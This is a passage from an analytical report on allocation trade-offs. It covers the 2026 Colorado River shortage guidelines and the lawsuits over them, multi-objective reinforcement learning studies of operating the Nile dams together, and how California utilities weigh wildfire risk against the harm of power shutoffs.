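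The government has good reason to worry about the threshold. Reclamation's June 2026 projection, which still used the expiring rules, had Powell reaching 3,490 feet in the spring of 2027, according to Basin Now's *Bureau Of Reclamation Releases 'June 24-Month Study'* (2026). But the threshold depends on the dam's current outlets, and better ones could lower it. That would shift some of the burden from water users to whoever paid for the construction. The four kinds of operating rule that Reclamation compared did not include rebuilding the outlets, so the EIS does not show whether doing so would be better.

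### The first guidelines go to court

For 2027 and 2028, the guidelines cut the Lower Basin's supply by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, two and a half times the largest cut in the 2007 rules. They divide this cut as the states proposed if the Lower Basin states sign the necessary agreements. Lower Basin water users would conserve another 700,000 acre-feet in total from 2026 to 2028 under voluntary agreements. The Upper Basin states face no mandatory cut.

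The guidelines create a federal pool of up to 450,000 acre-feet in Lake Mead. The pool will first meet the government's obligations under tribal water settlements. Any remaining water can replace up to a quarter of what certain Arizona tribes lose through the cuts. This is one of the few cases where a specific amount of water is set aside to address harm as one party defines it.

Nevada and its main water agencies sued on August 24, three days after Burgum signed the decision. They asked a federal court to set it aside, partly because the Upper Basin faced no mandatory cuts. They argued that the decision could leave Las Vegas and its surrounding cities with less than 86,500 acre-feet a year, about 60 per cent below their use in 2024. John Entsminger, who heads the Southern Nevada Water Authority, told KSL that "conservation has its limits".

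The 86,500 figure appears to describe the worst case the framework allows. It is almost exactly Nevada's normal 300,000 acre-feet minus its modelled share of a 3.0 maf cut. Under the states' proposed division for 2027 and 2028, Nevada would still receive 250,000 acre-feet, more than the roughly 216,000 its own comparison implies it used in 2024. Its objection is therefore much stronger against the ten-year limits than against the first two years. But a city has to plan its water supply more than two years ahead, so it cannot safely ignore those limits.

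Utah's House speaker said the suit made a "difficult situation more difficult" (*Utah House speaker criticizes Nevada’s Colorado River lawsuit*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). Thakore (2026) reported in *Everyone loses if the Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court* that experts feared litigation would be costly and unproductive. A court could reject the government's procedure or its reading of the law, but neither ruling would add water to the river.

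Arizona moved to join Nevada's case on October 16. It faces the deepest near-term cuts (Heath, 2026, *'Drawing a line in the sand'*). It argues that the plan would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government's Plan for the Colorado River*). In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). The cuts are due to begin on January 1, 2027.

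## Dams on the Nile: three countries, four objectives

Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt disagree about how Ethiopia should run its new dam on the Blue Nile. No authority above them can impose a framework, as the US federal government could when the seven Colorado River states failed to agree. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) uses the conflict as a test for multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which a program learns from a separate reward for each objective and usually returns a set of policies. Unlike most of the work on the Colorado and Lake Ontario, the study uses actual reinforcement learning, but only in simulation.

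### A finished dam and no agreement

The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam (GERD) stands upstream of two Sudanese dams, Roseires and Sennar. The White Nile and the Atbara join the river below them, and the river then fills the lake behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam. Ethiopia launched the project in 2011 and inaugurated the dam in 2025.

Ethiopia wants the dam for electricity, which only 27 per cent of its people had, according to a figure from 2018 or earlier cited by Osika and colleagues. Turbines don't use water up, so most of what enters the reservoir eventually reaches Sudan and Egypt, and much of the conflict is about when it arrives. A full reservoir gives Ethiopia more power from each cubic metre because the water falls further, but refilling it after a dry year holds back water that farmers downstream may need that season. Egypt fears for its food and energy supplies. Sudan at first opposed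 the dam alongside Egypt, then acknowledged that it would reduce flooding by making the Blue Nile's flow more regular, though it still worries about its water supply.

Ethiopia also rejects the older agreements that divide the river, because Egypt and Sudan made them without it. So the countries disagree about the baseline too, much as the two Colorado basins do.

Ethiopia runs the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on its own. In 15 years of talks, neither a committee of the three countries nor Washington, the United Nations or the African Union produced a settlement (Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026)). In June 2026, Egypt's water minister, Hani Sewilam, confirmed that Cairo had officially suspended negotiations (Egypt Independent's *Egypt reaffirms position on returning to GERD negotiations* (2026)). Ethiopia's water minister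 replied a month later that Egypt would gain more by returning to the frameworks already agreed for the talks (allAfrica's *Ethiopia Rejects Egypt's Latest GERD Accusations, Again Urges Return to Negotiated Framework* (2026)). On November 2, Egypt and Sudan called their water security "indivisible" and again demanded a binding agreement on the dam's operation (allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026)).

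### One policy for four dams

Each month in the simulation, a policy takes the month and how full each of the four reservoirs is as inputs. It then sets each dam's release as a percentage of the most that dam can let out. The simulator adds the month's net inflow to each reservoir, subtracts the release, and enforces minimum and maximum releases. A full run covers 20 years, or 240 monthly decisions.

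The program receives four rewards. Kontak (2024), in *Measuring the Performance of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning algorithms*, a Delft bachelor's thesis on the same river, gives the exact definitions:

- Egypt's irrigation deficit is the water its irrigation districts demand but do not receive, added up over all the months.
- Sudan's irrigation deficit uses the same formula.
- The Aswan level is the number of months in which the lake stands high enough to generate power, which means 159 metres above sea level.
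- Ethiopia's hydropower is the total energy that the GERD generates.

A single policy controls all four dams, so Ethiopia's release can depend on how full Aswan is, and Egypt's on how full the GERD is. This is a sensible way to find out what the three countries could achieve together, but it assumes what Kontak calls "cooperation, goodwill and willingness for compromises", and Ethiopia has not agreed to let other countries' needs determine its releases. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement would compare it with what it expects without one, and the four rewards of a jointly run river do not include that comparison.

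The five numbers also restrict the rules a policy can express. They include no rainfall or recent inflow, so a policy can respond to a drought only after the reservoirs have begun to fall. If the reservoirs were full, it could not follow a clause that required Ethiopia to release more water after two dry years.

### What the four rewards settle in advance

Egypt has two of the four objectives, while Ethiopia and Sudan have one each. The Pareto front uses no weights, so Egypt's concerns do not count double there. The second objective does give Egypt another way to keep a policy on the front, because a policy with an unusually good Aswan level stays there even if it is poor for everyone's farms and for Ethiopian power. If a researcher draws weights evenly across the four objectives, Egypt's concerns receive half the total weight on average, and those of Ethiopia and Sudan receive a quarter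 each.

There is a good argument for giving Egypt both objectives, because they can conflict. Releasing water from Aswan helps Egyptian farmers but lowers the lake, and a single "Egypt" score would hide a choice that Egyptians might want to see. But the other countries also have more than one interest. Sudan's expected benefit from the dam was less flooding, and no reward measures floods, so a policy could give up all of that benefit for a little more Ethiopian power without any loss on the four objectives. River ecology and Sudanese electricity have no reward either.

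The Conowingo model squares shortages, but the irrigation deficits here are simply added up, so 20 mild shortages can score the same as one terrible year. Egypt probably fears the terrible year much more. The Aswan reward counts months, as the Lake Como study counts flood days, so it ignores how far the lake has fallen. It also doesn't increase with power generated above the minimum level, whereas Ethiopia's reward rises with every megawatt-hour.

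The most politically sensitive word is "deficit". A deficit is a shortfall from demand, so the simulator needs a figure for how much water Egyptian and Sudanese farms demand each month. Any figure based on present use makes that use the baseline, which is close to the position Ethiopia rejects. The rewards leave out water that Ethiopian farmers might one day want to take from the river.

### Three ways to learn a set of policies

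Osika and colleagues tested three MORL algorithms that can handle continuous releases and more than two objectives.

GPI-LS (generalised policy improvement with linear support) combines the objectives into a weighted sum. It trains a policy for one set of weights, then finds the weights at which a new policy could bring the most improvement and trains the next policy for those. Given new weights, it compares the actions that its existing policies would take in each state and picks the action with the highest estimated weighted total. If the estimates are accurate, the resulting policy does at least as well for those weights as any of the existing ones. Because the method depends on weighted sums, it cannot target compromises in the concave parts of the Pareto front.

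PCN (Pareto Conditioned Network) trains one neural network on records of its own past runs. For each recorded step, the network receives the state and the results that followed until the end of the run, and learns to predict the action taken. A user can then request a result, such as a specific amount of power and specific deficits, and the network chooses the actions most likely to produce it. The method assumes that an action in a given state always has the same effect. On a real river, a good result in the records may be due more to a wet year than to the actions.

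CAPQL (Concave-Augmented Pareto Q-learning) also starts from weights, but adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions. The bonus makes the total score nonlinear, so intermediate policies can score highest where a plain weighted sum would jump between extremes. A single network takes the weights as input and can produce a policy for any set of them.

The baseline was the evolutionary policy search that water researchers had already used for the Conowingo Dam.

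### How to measure a set of policies

The main measure was hypervolume, as in the Lake Como study. Suppose two policies are scored on Ethiopian power and Egyptian water, with zero as the worst acceptable result on each. One policy scores 4 on power and 1 on water, and the other scores 1 and 4. On a graph, each policy covers the rectangle between its point and the zero point, which contains every result that the policy equals or beats. The rectangles each have an area of 4 and overlap by 1, so the set's hypervolume is the total area they cover, 7. With four objectives, the rectangles become four-dimensional boxes, but the calculation is the same.

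Adding a compromise policy that scores 2 on both objectives raises the hypervolume from 7 to 8. Adding an extreme policy that scores 12 for power and 0.5 for water raises it from 7 to 11, although Egypt would never accept that policy. Kontak likewise criticises hypervolume because extreme policies can raise it greatly while being useless for balancing the objectives, and useful trade-offs close to existing policies add little.

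The number of dimensions also affects how a hypervolume percentage should be read. If every policy in a set came 9 per cent closer to the zero point on all four objectives, the hypervolume would fall to about 68 per cent of its original value, because 0.91 to the fourth power is roughly 0.68. A set of excellent policies with one large region missing could have the same score and might be much worse for a negotiator.

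### What the programs found

The 2025 results and those of a later test with the same four objectives are averages over five training runs. The later results come from *MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public toolkit for building such river simulations.

| | Policies, 2025 | Hypervolume, 2025 | Policies, 2026 | Hypervolume, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary policy search | 327 | 100% | 845 | 100% |
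| GPI-LS | 41 | 68% | 28 | 90% |
| PCN | 51 | 10% | 52 | 28% |
| CAPQL | 9 | 1% | 31 | 20% |

The text of the 2025 paper gives the hypervolumes of both PCN and CAPQL as 10–11 per cent of the baseline's. The CAPQL figure appears to be a mistake, because the paper's table lists about 2 million for CAPQL and 221 million for the baseline, which makes CAPQL's hypervolume a little under 1 per cent of the baseline's.

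Part of the gap in 2025 may be due to unequal training. The MORL algorithms trained for 200,000 monthly steps, or about 830 runs of 20 years. The evolutionary search evaluated 20,000 candidate policies, which at one 20-year run each is 4.8 million steps, 24 times as many. Osika and colleagues set these limits at the point where results seemed to stop improving. That is a reasonable rule, but a learner can stop improving for a while and then start again. In the 2026 test, where each program had 48 hours of computing time, PCN began to improve only after 20 hours.

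GPI-LS came close to the baseline in 2026 and also nearly matched it on expected utility, the average benefit to users with different weights, scoring 58.7 against 61.6. This weakens, for the Nile, the clear 2025 finding that specialised water methods beat MORL. The other two programs still did badly. PCN struggled to keep the lake at Aswan high enough, and CAPQL's policies clustered at the extremes. Osika and colleagues suspect that the randomness in CAPQL's policies kept it from settling.

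The programs did much worse with more objectives. On the Susquehanna, where the toolkit uses the six objectives of the Conowingo studies, GPI-LS reached 18 per cent of the baseline's hypervolume, CAPQL 3 per cent and PCN 0.2 per cent. CAPQL still achieved 98 per cent of the baseline's expected utility, or average benefit, and did well on every objective except recreation. Someone who looked only at the average would have seen little sign of the harm to people who use the lake at weekends.

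Kontak tried another MORL method on the Nile. It adjusts a whole population of policies to increase their hypervolume, and the evolutionary baseline beat it too. At first the program learned nothing because its releases were so small that the simulator raised them all to the legal minimum, and every policy received the same reward. Multiplying the releases by 100 solved the problem. An error like this is easy to notice when nothing improves, but a milder version could remove some policies from the set undetected.

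### Compromises that nobody found

Negotiators may miss a workable compromise if the search doesn't find it. Suppose Ethiopia insists on at least 90 per cent of its maximum power, and Egypt will accept a shortfall of at most 10 per cent. The program returns one policy that gives Ethiopia 85 per cent of its maximum power and another that gives it 95 per cent but leaves Egypt 14 per cent short. Both governments could conclude that no deal exists, although a policy the program missed would give Ethiopia 91 per cent and leave Egypt 9 per cent short.

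With four objectives, gaps of this kind are hard to avoid. Three of the results can vary fairly freely before the fourth is fixed, so the front is roughly a three-dimensional surface. If evenly spaced, the 28 policies that GPI-LS found in 2026 would give about three positions in each direction, and the 845 policies of the evolutionary search would give about nine.

Osika and colleagues see an advantage in the smaller set because fewer policies are easier for people to choose from, and negotiators are unlikely to want to read through 800 operating policies. But an analyst can easily reduce 800 policies to 28 representative ones and return to the full set when the talks narrow to one region of the front. An analyst who starts with 28 would have to run another search at that point.

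The measure of spacing, called sparsity, can also mislead. It is low when neighbouring policies are close together, even if they cover little of the front. In 2025 CAPQL had a seemingly better sparsity than GPI-LS (7.7 against 151), but it had found only nine policies, in a narrow part of the front.

Training also involves chance, which affects the set of policies some programs return more than others. Osika and colleagues measured how far each policy from one training run was from its nearest counterpart in another. The average distance was about twice as large for PCN as for the evolutionary search, and two of PCN's runs explored opposite regions of the front. GPI-LS was nearly as consistent as the evolutionary search. If Egyptian and Ethiopian experts each trained PCN on the same simulator with the same rewards, they could get different lists of what is possible, and each side might suspect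 the other of cheating. Merging the policies from several runs reduces this problem if both sides agree to use the merged set.

### Rival definitions of a fair division

Even a front with no gaps would leave the three countries to choose a policy from it. In *Distributive Justice and Sustainability Goals in Transboundary Rivers*, a study of the Nile, Yalew, Kwakkel and Doorn (2021) point out that international water law asks for "equitable and reasonable use" without giving clear criteria. Several researchers at Delft have therefore tried to include fairness in the calculation, and found that different definitions of fairness lead to different policies.

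An invented example shows how easily this happens. Three plans meet different percentages of three countries' needs.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs met in each country | 40, 70, 100 | 34, 88, 88 | 30, 95, 100 |
| Total | 210 | 210 | 225 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Sum of squared gaps | 5,400 | 5,832 | 9,150 |

A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, picks plan C. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, adds up the gaps between every pair of countries and divides by a multiple of the average. By this measure, plan B is the most equal. Squaring the gaps before adding them makes plan A the most equal, because one large gap then counts for more than several small ones. Plan A is also best for the worst-off country. So two people who both want equality can recommend different plans because they measure it differently.

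Rimon (2023), in *Exploring distributive justice in water resource allocation*, tested this on the Conowingo Dam. The thesis keeps the six original objectives and adds equality among them as a seventh. It defines equality in six ways by combining two measures, the Gini coefficient and Euclidean distance (which squares the gaps), with three summaries of inequality over the year: the average of the daily values, the variation from month to month, and the ratio of the two.

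The added objective made the results more equal, but the more equality a definition produced, the further the front moved from the original one. Euclidean distance gave more equal results than the Gini coefficient, but the Gini coefficient kept more of the original objectives' performance. The method of summarising the year mattered less, although the ratio improved neither equality nor performance. An agency that asked its modellers for "a fair policy" would get a different set of policies to choose from depending on how they defined equality, which most people would take for a technical detail.

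Rimon applies equality to objectives, such as power revenue and Baltimore's water supply, not to people. Using it on the four Nile rewards would bring back the list's imbalance, because two of the four are Egypt's, and could therefore treat the countries unequally. Rimon recommends that future work choose deliberately which objectives an equality measure should cover.

Znabei, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Distributive Justice in Multi-Objective Optimization*, studied the Nile with objectives for irrigation, hydropower and urban supply in the three countries. They compared filtering the usual Pareto front for fair policies with making fairness an objective of the search. The two approaches produced significantly different trade-offs. Searching with a utilitarian principle improved the system's overall performance. An egalitarian principle gave a more varied set of policies,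 and a prioritarian one, which gives extra weight to those who are worse off, sharpened the conflicts between objectives. Their conference abstract reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

The order matters because filtering can only select from the policies the search has kept. Suppose one policy meets 90, 60 and 90 per cent of the three countries' needs, and another meets 60 per cent in all three. An ordinary search discards the second, because no country does better under it and two do worse. A search with an equality objective keeps it, because it is perfectly equal. Philosophers call this the levelling-down problem, and few governments would sign such a policy. The extra policies that an egalitarian search produces may therefore include both useful compromises and policies that nobody should want.

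Other work suggests that the effect is not limited to Delft's models. Mohamed, Bierkens and colleagues (2026) compared a utilitarian principle with one that favours the worst off and one that requires only that everyone have enough, and found that the choice can fundamentally change the trade-offs in water planning. None of these studies shows which principle is right. In *Intergenerational justice and trade-off analysis in water resources management of the Nile*, Yalew, Kwakkel and colleagues (2021) would let the people affected set the values, and add that most models include only the needs of people alive now. The Delft simulation gives no weight to anything that happens after year 20.

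### What a negotiator could do with it

None of these Nile studies describes a minister or negotiator using its policies. Osika and colleagues built their simulation mainly to compare algorithms, and Kontak warns that the policies in the thesis should not be used as official guidelines.

In August 2026 Massad Boulos, an adviser to President Trump, said the United States was ready to restart the talks and give the three countries technical support, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Signals Readiness to Resume GERD Mediation As Nile Dispute Persists* (2026). If the talks resume, a shared simulator could help with a narrow question, such as how much power Ethiopia would lose by guaranteeing a certain release in dry years. To answer it, the modellers would have to add recent inflows to the model's state variables, count severe shortages separately, and measure flooding in Sudan.

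Stability, meaning whether the parties would stick to a policy, is harder to model than the river. *Operationalising stability and fairness in transboundary water resource allocations*, another Delft study of the Susquehanna, judged finished policies by their fairness and stability. Games in which each party acted for itself tended to favour the status quo, which reflects how hard it is to get many parties to agree on anything else. On the Nile, the status quo is a finished dam that Ethiopia runs without a binding rule. Ethiopia therefore has less reason to accept a new rule than Egypt and Sudan have to ask for one, and a better search algorithm would not change that.

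## Power shutoffs in California: fire risk against the harm of a blackout

A California power company that cuts off its customers has to explain the decision to a regulator, whereas no authority above Ethiopia can make it justify how it runs its dam. In a dry windstorm, a falling branch or a snapped wire can make a live power line spark. The company can leave the line on and risk a fire, or switch it off and harm the people who depend on it. It makes this choice for each circuit as the wind changes, and again in later storms.

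Fires from power lines tend to be larger and more damaging than others because lines often fail in the same winds that spread flames, according to *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (2020). Only switching a line off completely removes the risk. After deadly power-line fires in 2017 and 2018, California's utilities made more use of these deliberate blackouts, which they call public safety power shutoffs.

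The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the three largest power companies: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison, and San Diego Gas & Electric. PG&E and Edison describe their shutoff policies as written rules, supported by weather forecasts, machine-learning models and fire simulations. Neither company describes using RL.

### Who loses from a live line and from a dead one

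People who live in the fire zone want to avoid a burned home or a death, but they often lose power too. A blackout can be dangerous for someone who relies on a medical device. Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event Report* (2025) counts 11,740 customers in the utility's programme for medical needs among those it cut off that January. Businesses lose revenue, and households lose food and sometimes pay for somewhere else to stay.

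California courts can make a utility pay for fire damage even if it was not negligent, according to PG&E's annual report for 2024, which CapEdge reproduces. The courts reason that the whole community benefits from the power lines and should share the loss, and that the utility can recover the money through its rates. But the regulator may refuse to allow this. A utility therefore has a strong financial reason to avoid starting a fire and a weaker one to avoid a blackout, which mostly harms its customers.

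Customers also pay for the company's spending on fire prevention. Voice of San Diego's *Utilities Value Human Life Too Much, Regulators Believe* (2025) quotes Tom Long, formerly of The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, who accuses the utilities of "goldplating". He says they favour construction projects because they earn a profit on them. By law, the commission must protect both public safety and "just and reasonable" rates.

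### The wind rule and the regulator's test

Southern California Edison's shutoff policy has two main conditions, according to its *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 26, 2026 De-Energization Event* (2026). The first is a fire index from 1 to 17 that combines wind, dry air and dry vegetation. It has to reach 13 in most areas and 12 on the coast. The second is wind speed. For bare wire, the starting threshold is a steady 31 mph or gusts of 46 mph, or a lower figure where such winds would be very unusual. For a circuit made entirely of insulated wire, the figures are 40 and 58 mph.

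Edison then lowers the wind threshold for a circuit in poor condition, or when firefighters are already busy elsewhere. It can also cut power before the wind reaches the threshold. In January 2025 it shut off the Acres circuit when the wind was a steady 24.2 mph with gusts of 35.2 mph. The circuit's threshold was a steady 27.9 mph or gusts of 41.4 mph. Fires were already burning across the region, and strong winds had at times grounded the firefighting aircraft. Officials can ask Edison to delay a shutoff, for instance to keep water pumps running or to finish an evacuation.

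The commission set its conditions for shutoffs in decisions from 2019 to 2021. A shutoff must be a last resort. Afterward, the company has to produce a report that explains which alternatives it considered, estimates the harm to customers and the public, and shows that the benefit outweighed that harm.

The commission asks for harms to be weighed against each other, but Southern California Edison's thresholds work more like a constraint. Edison writes that a fire in high wind and dry fuel "is not an acceptable risk", and that the estimated probability of equipment failure does not directly affect its thresholds.

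PG&E's models, trained on about 500,000 past outages, estimate the chance that the weather will cause an ignition and multiply it by the chance that the fire will become catastrophic. The company also compares the harms of a fire and a blackout. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2025) says that the company's meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even where this comparison rates the blackout as more harmful, because the fire simulation covers only eight hours and can greatly understate the damage.

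### How a risk score put a price on life

The method behind these comparisons comes from CPUC's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Safety Model Assessment Proceeding (S-MAP) Settlement Agreement* (2018). The commission wanted utilities to rank their risks, and the spending that would reduce them, in a uniform way. The decision required each company to build a multi-attribute value function, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum of the different harms:

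score = sum of [weight × 100 × (amount of harm ÷ top of its range)]

Each company chose its own ranges and weights but had to give safety at least 40 per cent of the total weight. It could also replace the straight-line scaling with a curve. An example in the CPUC's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022) compares the score with fixed dollar values for the same accident.

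| Harm | Range | Weight | Points | Dollar value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | 0–100 | 50% | 10 | $200 million |
| 500 million customer-minutes without power | 0–2 billion | 25% | 6.25 | $1.25 billion |
| $1 billion in losses | $0–2 billion | 25% | 12.5 | $1 billion |
| Total | | | 28.75 | $2.45 billion |

The dollar column uses $10 million for a death and $2.50 for a customer-minute (one customer without power for one minute). Deaths make up 35 per cent of the points but only 8 per cent of the dollars.

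The points also imply a dollar value for a life. One death adds half a point, and so does a loss of $40 million. If the company widens its range for financial losses from $2 billion to $5 billion, a loss must reach $100 million to add half a point. The implied value of a life is then two and a half times as high, even though safety still has 50 per cent of the weight. A rule that safety must have at least 40 per cent of the weight therefore guarantees very little unless it also fixes the ranges.

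The commission's staff found implied values of about $100 million per life in recent company filings, roughly ten times the figures government agencies use. Voice of San Diego reports that the staff compared the old scoring to adding "two rotten apples, seven rotten oranges and two missing dollars".

### Dollars in place of points

In December 2022 the commission told the companies to express each harm in dollars when they plan spending. For deaths, they use the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.8 million for 2021 and rises each year with prices and incomes. The value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $118 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death.

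A company may choose another value for a death within a federal health department's range, $5.4 to $17.5 million for 2021, if it justifies the choice and shows how the new value changes the results. A serious injury counts as a quarter of a death unless the company uses a finer scale, which runs from 0.003 of a death for a minor injury to 0.593 for a critical one.

The standard tool for estimating the cost of blackouts is the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It gives separate estimates for homes, shops and offices, and industry, and accounts for the length of the outage. In 2022 it could not accurately estimate the cost of outages longer than 16 hours, which is a serious gap for shutoffs. The laboratory was updating it in three phases, according to slides from CPUC (2025).

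The company then calculates a cost-benefit ratio, which CPUC (2023) defines as

ratio = present value of the harm avoided ÷ present value of the cost

Suppose a $20 million project would prevent half a death on average and have no other benefit. If a life is valued at $100 million, the project's ratio of benefit to cost is 2.5. If a life is valued at $11.8 million, the ratio is about 0.3. The companies must rank their projects by this ratio, but they may choose a lower-ranked one if they explain why.

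PG&E (2024) reports that its 2024 plan was the first to use the new method and that it included deaths and injuries that long blackouts cause indirectly. SoCalGas and SDG&E, the two southern companies owned by Sempra, followed in May 2025 with their *Risk Quantification Framework* (2025), which includes further changes that the commission made in 2024.

### Arguments over the price

Edison opposed the change, saying that a specific price on life raises ethical issues and that the value of a statistical life does not directly enter its business decisions. The CPUC replied that the old scores already included a hidden value for preventing deaths. This is a good answer to the objection that using dollars puts a price on life where there was none. It doesn't settle whether a figure borrowed from transport policy is right for wildfires, where people in the hills bear most of the danger and customers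 in the city help pay to reduce it.

TURN supported dollar values but saw an advantage in the old method, which could include a harm that nobody knew how to price. The commission agreed, and expected the parties to find reasonable prices. That may be harder for some harms, such as injuries from wildfire smoke. The staff warned that the standard value of life was poorly suited to these injuries and wanted the companies to use separate research on them.

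The Sempra companies would accept a standard price of a life if they could still give extra weight to catastrophes, so that a fire that kills 100 people counts as worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. The commission kept this option open and postponed the details. But the extra weight can implicitly raise the price of a life again, much as the old ranges did.

Protect Our Communities Foundation feared that any choice of values would invite manipulation, which is why a company that departs from the standard has to publish the comparison. TURN and a residents' group also wanted the utilities to count the harm to health from unaffordable bills. The commission encouraged the utilities to study this but did not require it. Safety spending raises bills, so a project that prevents deaths from fire could harm some people who can no longer afford to heat or cool their homes.

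### One circuit at three prices

The new method applies to spending plans. In August 2026 Southern California Edison was still using the old scores to compare the harms of a fire and a shutoff:

| Harm | Weight | Range | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | 50% | 0–100 points | $100 million per point |
| Lost power | 25% | 0–2 billion customer-minutes | $2.50 per customer-minute |
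| Financial loss | 25% | $0–5 billion | $1 per dollar |

The last column divides each weight by its range and compares the result with the same calculation for money. Edison also assumes that every shutoff lasts 24 hours and costs each customer $250. It describes the $250 as an estimate of the compensation a household would accept for a day without power, and says it is not admitting that it owes anyone that amount.

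The Acres circuit serves 2,232 customers. In January 2025, a simulated fire there threatened 234 buildings and 1,836 acres. Southern California Edison gave the fire a score of 0.01892 and the blackout 0.00047. At the prices above, these scores equal $378 million for the fire and $9.4 million for the blackout. Of the blackout's cost, $8.0 million is for lost minutes, $0.6 million for the $250 losses and $0.8 million for deaths and injuries.

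Edison divides the fire score by the blackout score, which gives 40 for this circuit, and treats any result above 1 as support for a shutoff. Every circuit it shut off in January scored above 1. But the fire scores appear to be calculated as if a fire were certain. The published scores for Acres and four other circuits can be reproduced almost exactly from $1.56 million per building, $2,340 per acre and the cost of a day's outage, with no reduction for the chance that the line causes no fire. If so, a shutoff at a ratio of 40 is worthwhile only if the line has more than about a 1-in-40 chance of causing that fire.

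Suppose the chance is 3 per cent. This figure is invented, but patrols found 72 cases of damage or hazards on the 373 circuits that Edison shut off that month, or about one for every five circuits. The table shows how the decision depends on the price of a customer-minute.

| Price of a customer-minute | Cost of the blackout | Cost of the fire | 3% of the fire's cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
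| $0 | $1.4 million | $370 million | $11.1 million | Cut the power |
| $2.50 | $9.4 million | $378 million | $11.4 million | Cut the power |
| $5.00 | $17.5 million | $386 million | $11.6 million | Leave it on |

The fire's cost rises slightly because Edison assumes a fire would also leave the circuit without power for a day. The decision changes at about $3.12 per customer-minute. On the Aidan circuit, where the simulated fire threatened 978 buildings and the blackout affected only 974 customers, a 3 per cent chance would justify a shutoff at any of these prices. The price of a blackout matters most where many people would lose power to protect relatively few buildings.

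At $2.50 a minute, a day without power costs $3,600 per customer, about 14 times the $250 that Edison thinks a household would accept. That seems far too much for an ordinary household but possibly too little for a factory or a clinic, so it isn't clear whether the price should be raised or lowered.

Customers who rely on medical devices have little effect on the result of Edison's calculation. Edison multiplies the deaths and injuries from a blackout by a factor that reflects how many vulnerable and critical customers the circuit serves. For the Acres circuit, the factor is 1.2, which adds about $140,000 to a total of $9.4 million. PG&E applies its own factor to the length of the outage and to financial losses, which are likely to be the largest parts of the score.

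### From 2019 to 2026

At their peak in October 2019, the shutoffs left almost a million customer accounts without power. An account often serves a whole household, and Edison's tool assumes three people per account. By that estimate, nearly three million people would have been without power.

The same tool roughly estimates the harm to health, based partly on studies of the 2003 north-east and 2011 south-west blackouts and partly on reports from the 2019 shutoffs. Edison's published scores imply about one death, or four serious injuries, for every 325,000 customers without power for a day, before any adjustment for vulnerable people. At that rate, cutting power to a million customers for a day would cause about three deaths or the equivalent in injuries. This modelled estimate may be too high for planned shutoffs, because people usually have some warning.

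Shutoffs then became smaller for a while. In 2021 Edison reduced the customer-minutes lost to shutoffs by 45 per cent, and by 73 per cent on the circuits it had shut off most often, according to company slides published by SBCTA (2022), a county transport agency. It did this partly by moving customers to safer circuits and exempting some stretches of line.

The improvement did not last. Southern California Edison reports 14 shutoff events in 2025 and says it cut off more customers per event from 2023 to 2025 than in earlier years. It attributes the increase to extreme weather, better weather models and lower thresholds. Its January 2025 shutoff was the largest in its history, affecting 363,196 customers. PG&E's June 2025 shutoffs affected far fewer customers, 16,223, and the company says switching and other measures kept the power on for about 61,000 more.

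### Fires that did not start

Nobody can observe a fire that a shutoff prevented, so the companies look for damage before they turn the lines back on. PG&E found more than 80 cases of damage or hazards after its shutoff of September 2020 (YubaNet (2020)). Edison concluded from its 72 cases in January 2025 that it was "almost certain" the shutoff had prevented multiple fires. That seems right, given how many lines were damaged in very dry and windy conditions.

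It is hard to estimate how many fires a shutoff prevents, or how bad they would have been. Patrols count the damage and hazards they find on the lines afterward, but not all of the damage would have started a fire. The count also misses some dangers, such as a branch that touches a wire and blows away before a patrol arrives. After its June 2025 shutoff, PG&E found only two cases of damage and one hazard, and simulated a fire from each. Two of the simulated fires burned about 82,000 and 64,000 acres, and the third burned 159. These figures describe what could have happened if the lines had started fires, and they come from the company that has to justify the shutoff.

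A shutoff also prevents fires only from the lines it turns off. Edison turned off four large transmission lines in Eaton Canyon on January 12, 2025, when wildfires were already burning in the region. No customer lost power as a result, so the trade-off between fires and blackouts was much easier than on a local circuit. Under its 2026 rules, Edison turns off certain high-risk transmission lines near the start of a dangerous period, based on the forecast.

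### Taking turns without power

Even a shutoff that is clearly worthwhile can be unfair if the same places lose power every time. Kody, West and Molzahn's *Sharing the Load* (2022) starts from the premise that many combinations of line shutoffs reduce fire risk by about the same amount but black out different communities. It presents an optimisation method that balances fire risk, total lost power and fairness. It tests several ways of promoting fairness on a model grid in the south-western United States, using real California demand and fire forecasts from the 2021 season. This is a planning method, unlike the programs that switch lines to relieve overloads, which use reinforcement learning (RL).

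Sharing blackouts more fairly can increase the total energy lost. In an invented example, a power company can reduce fire risk equally in each storm by cutting a line to a village, which loses 100 units of energy, or a line to a town, which loses 110. A policy that minimises lost energy cuts off the village every time, so after ten storms the village has lost 1,000 units and the town none. If they take turns, the village loses 500 units and the town 550, for a total of 1,050, which is 5 per cent more.

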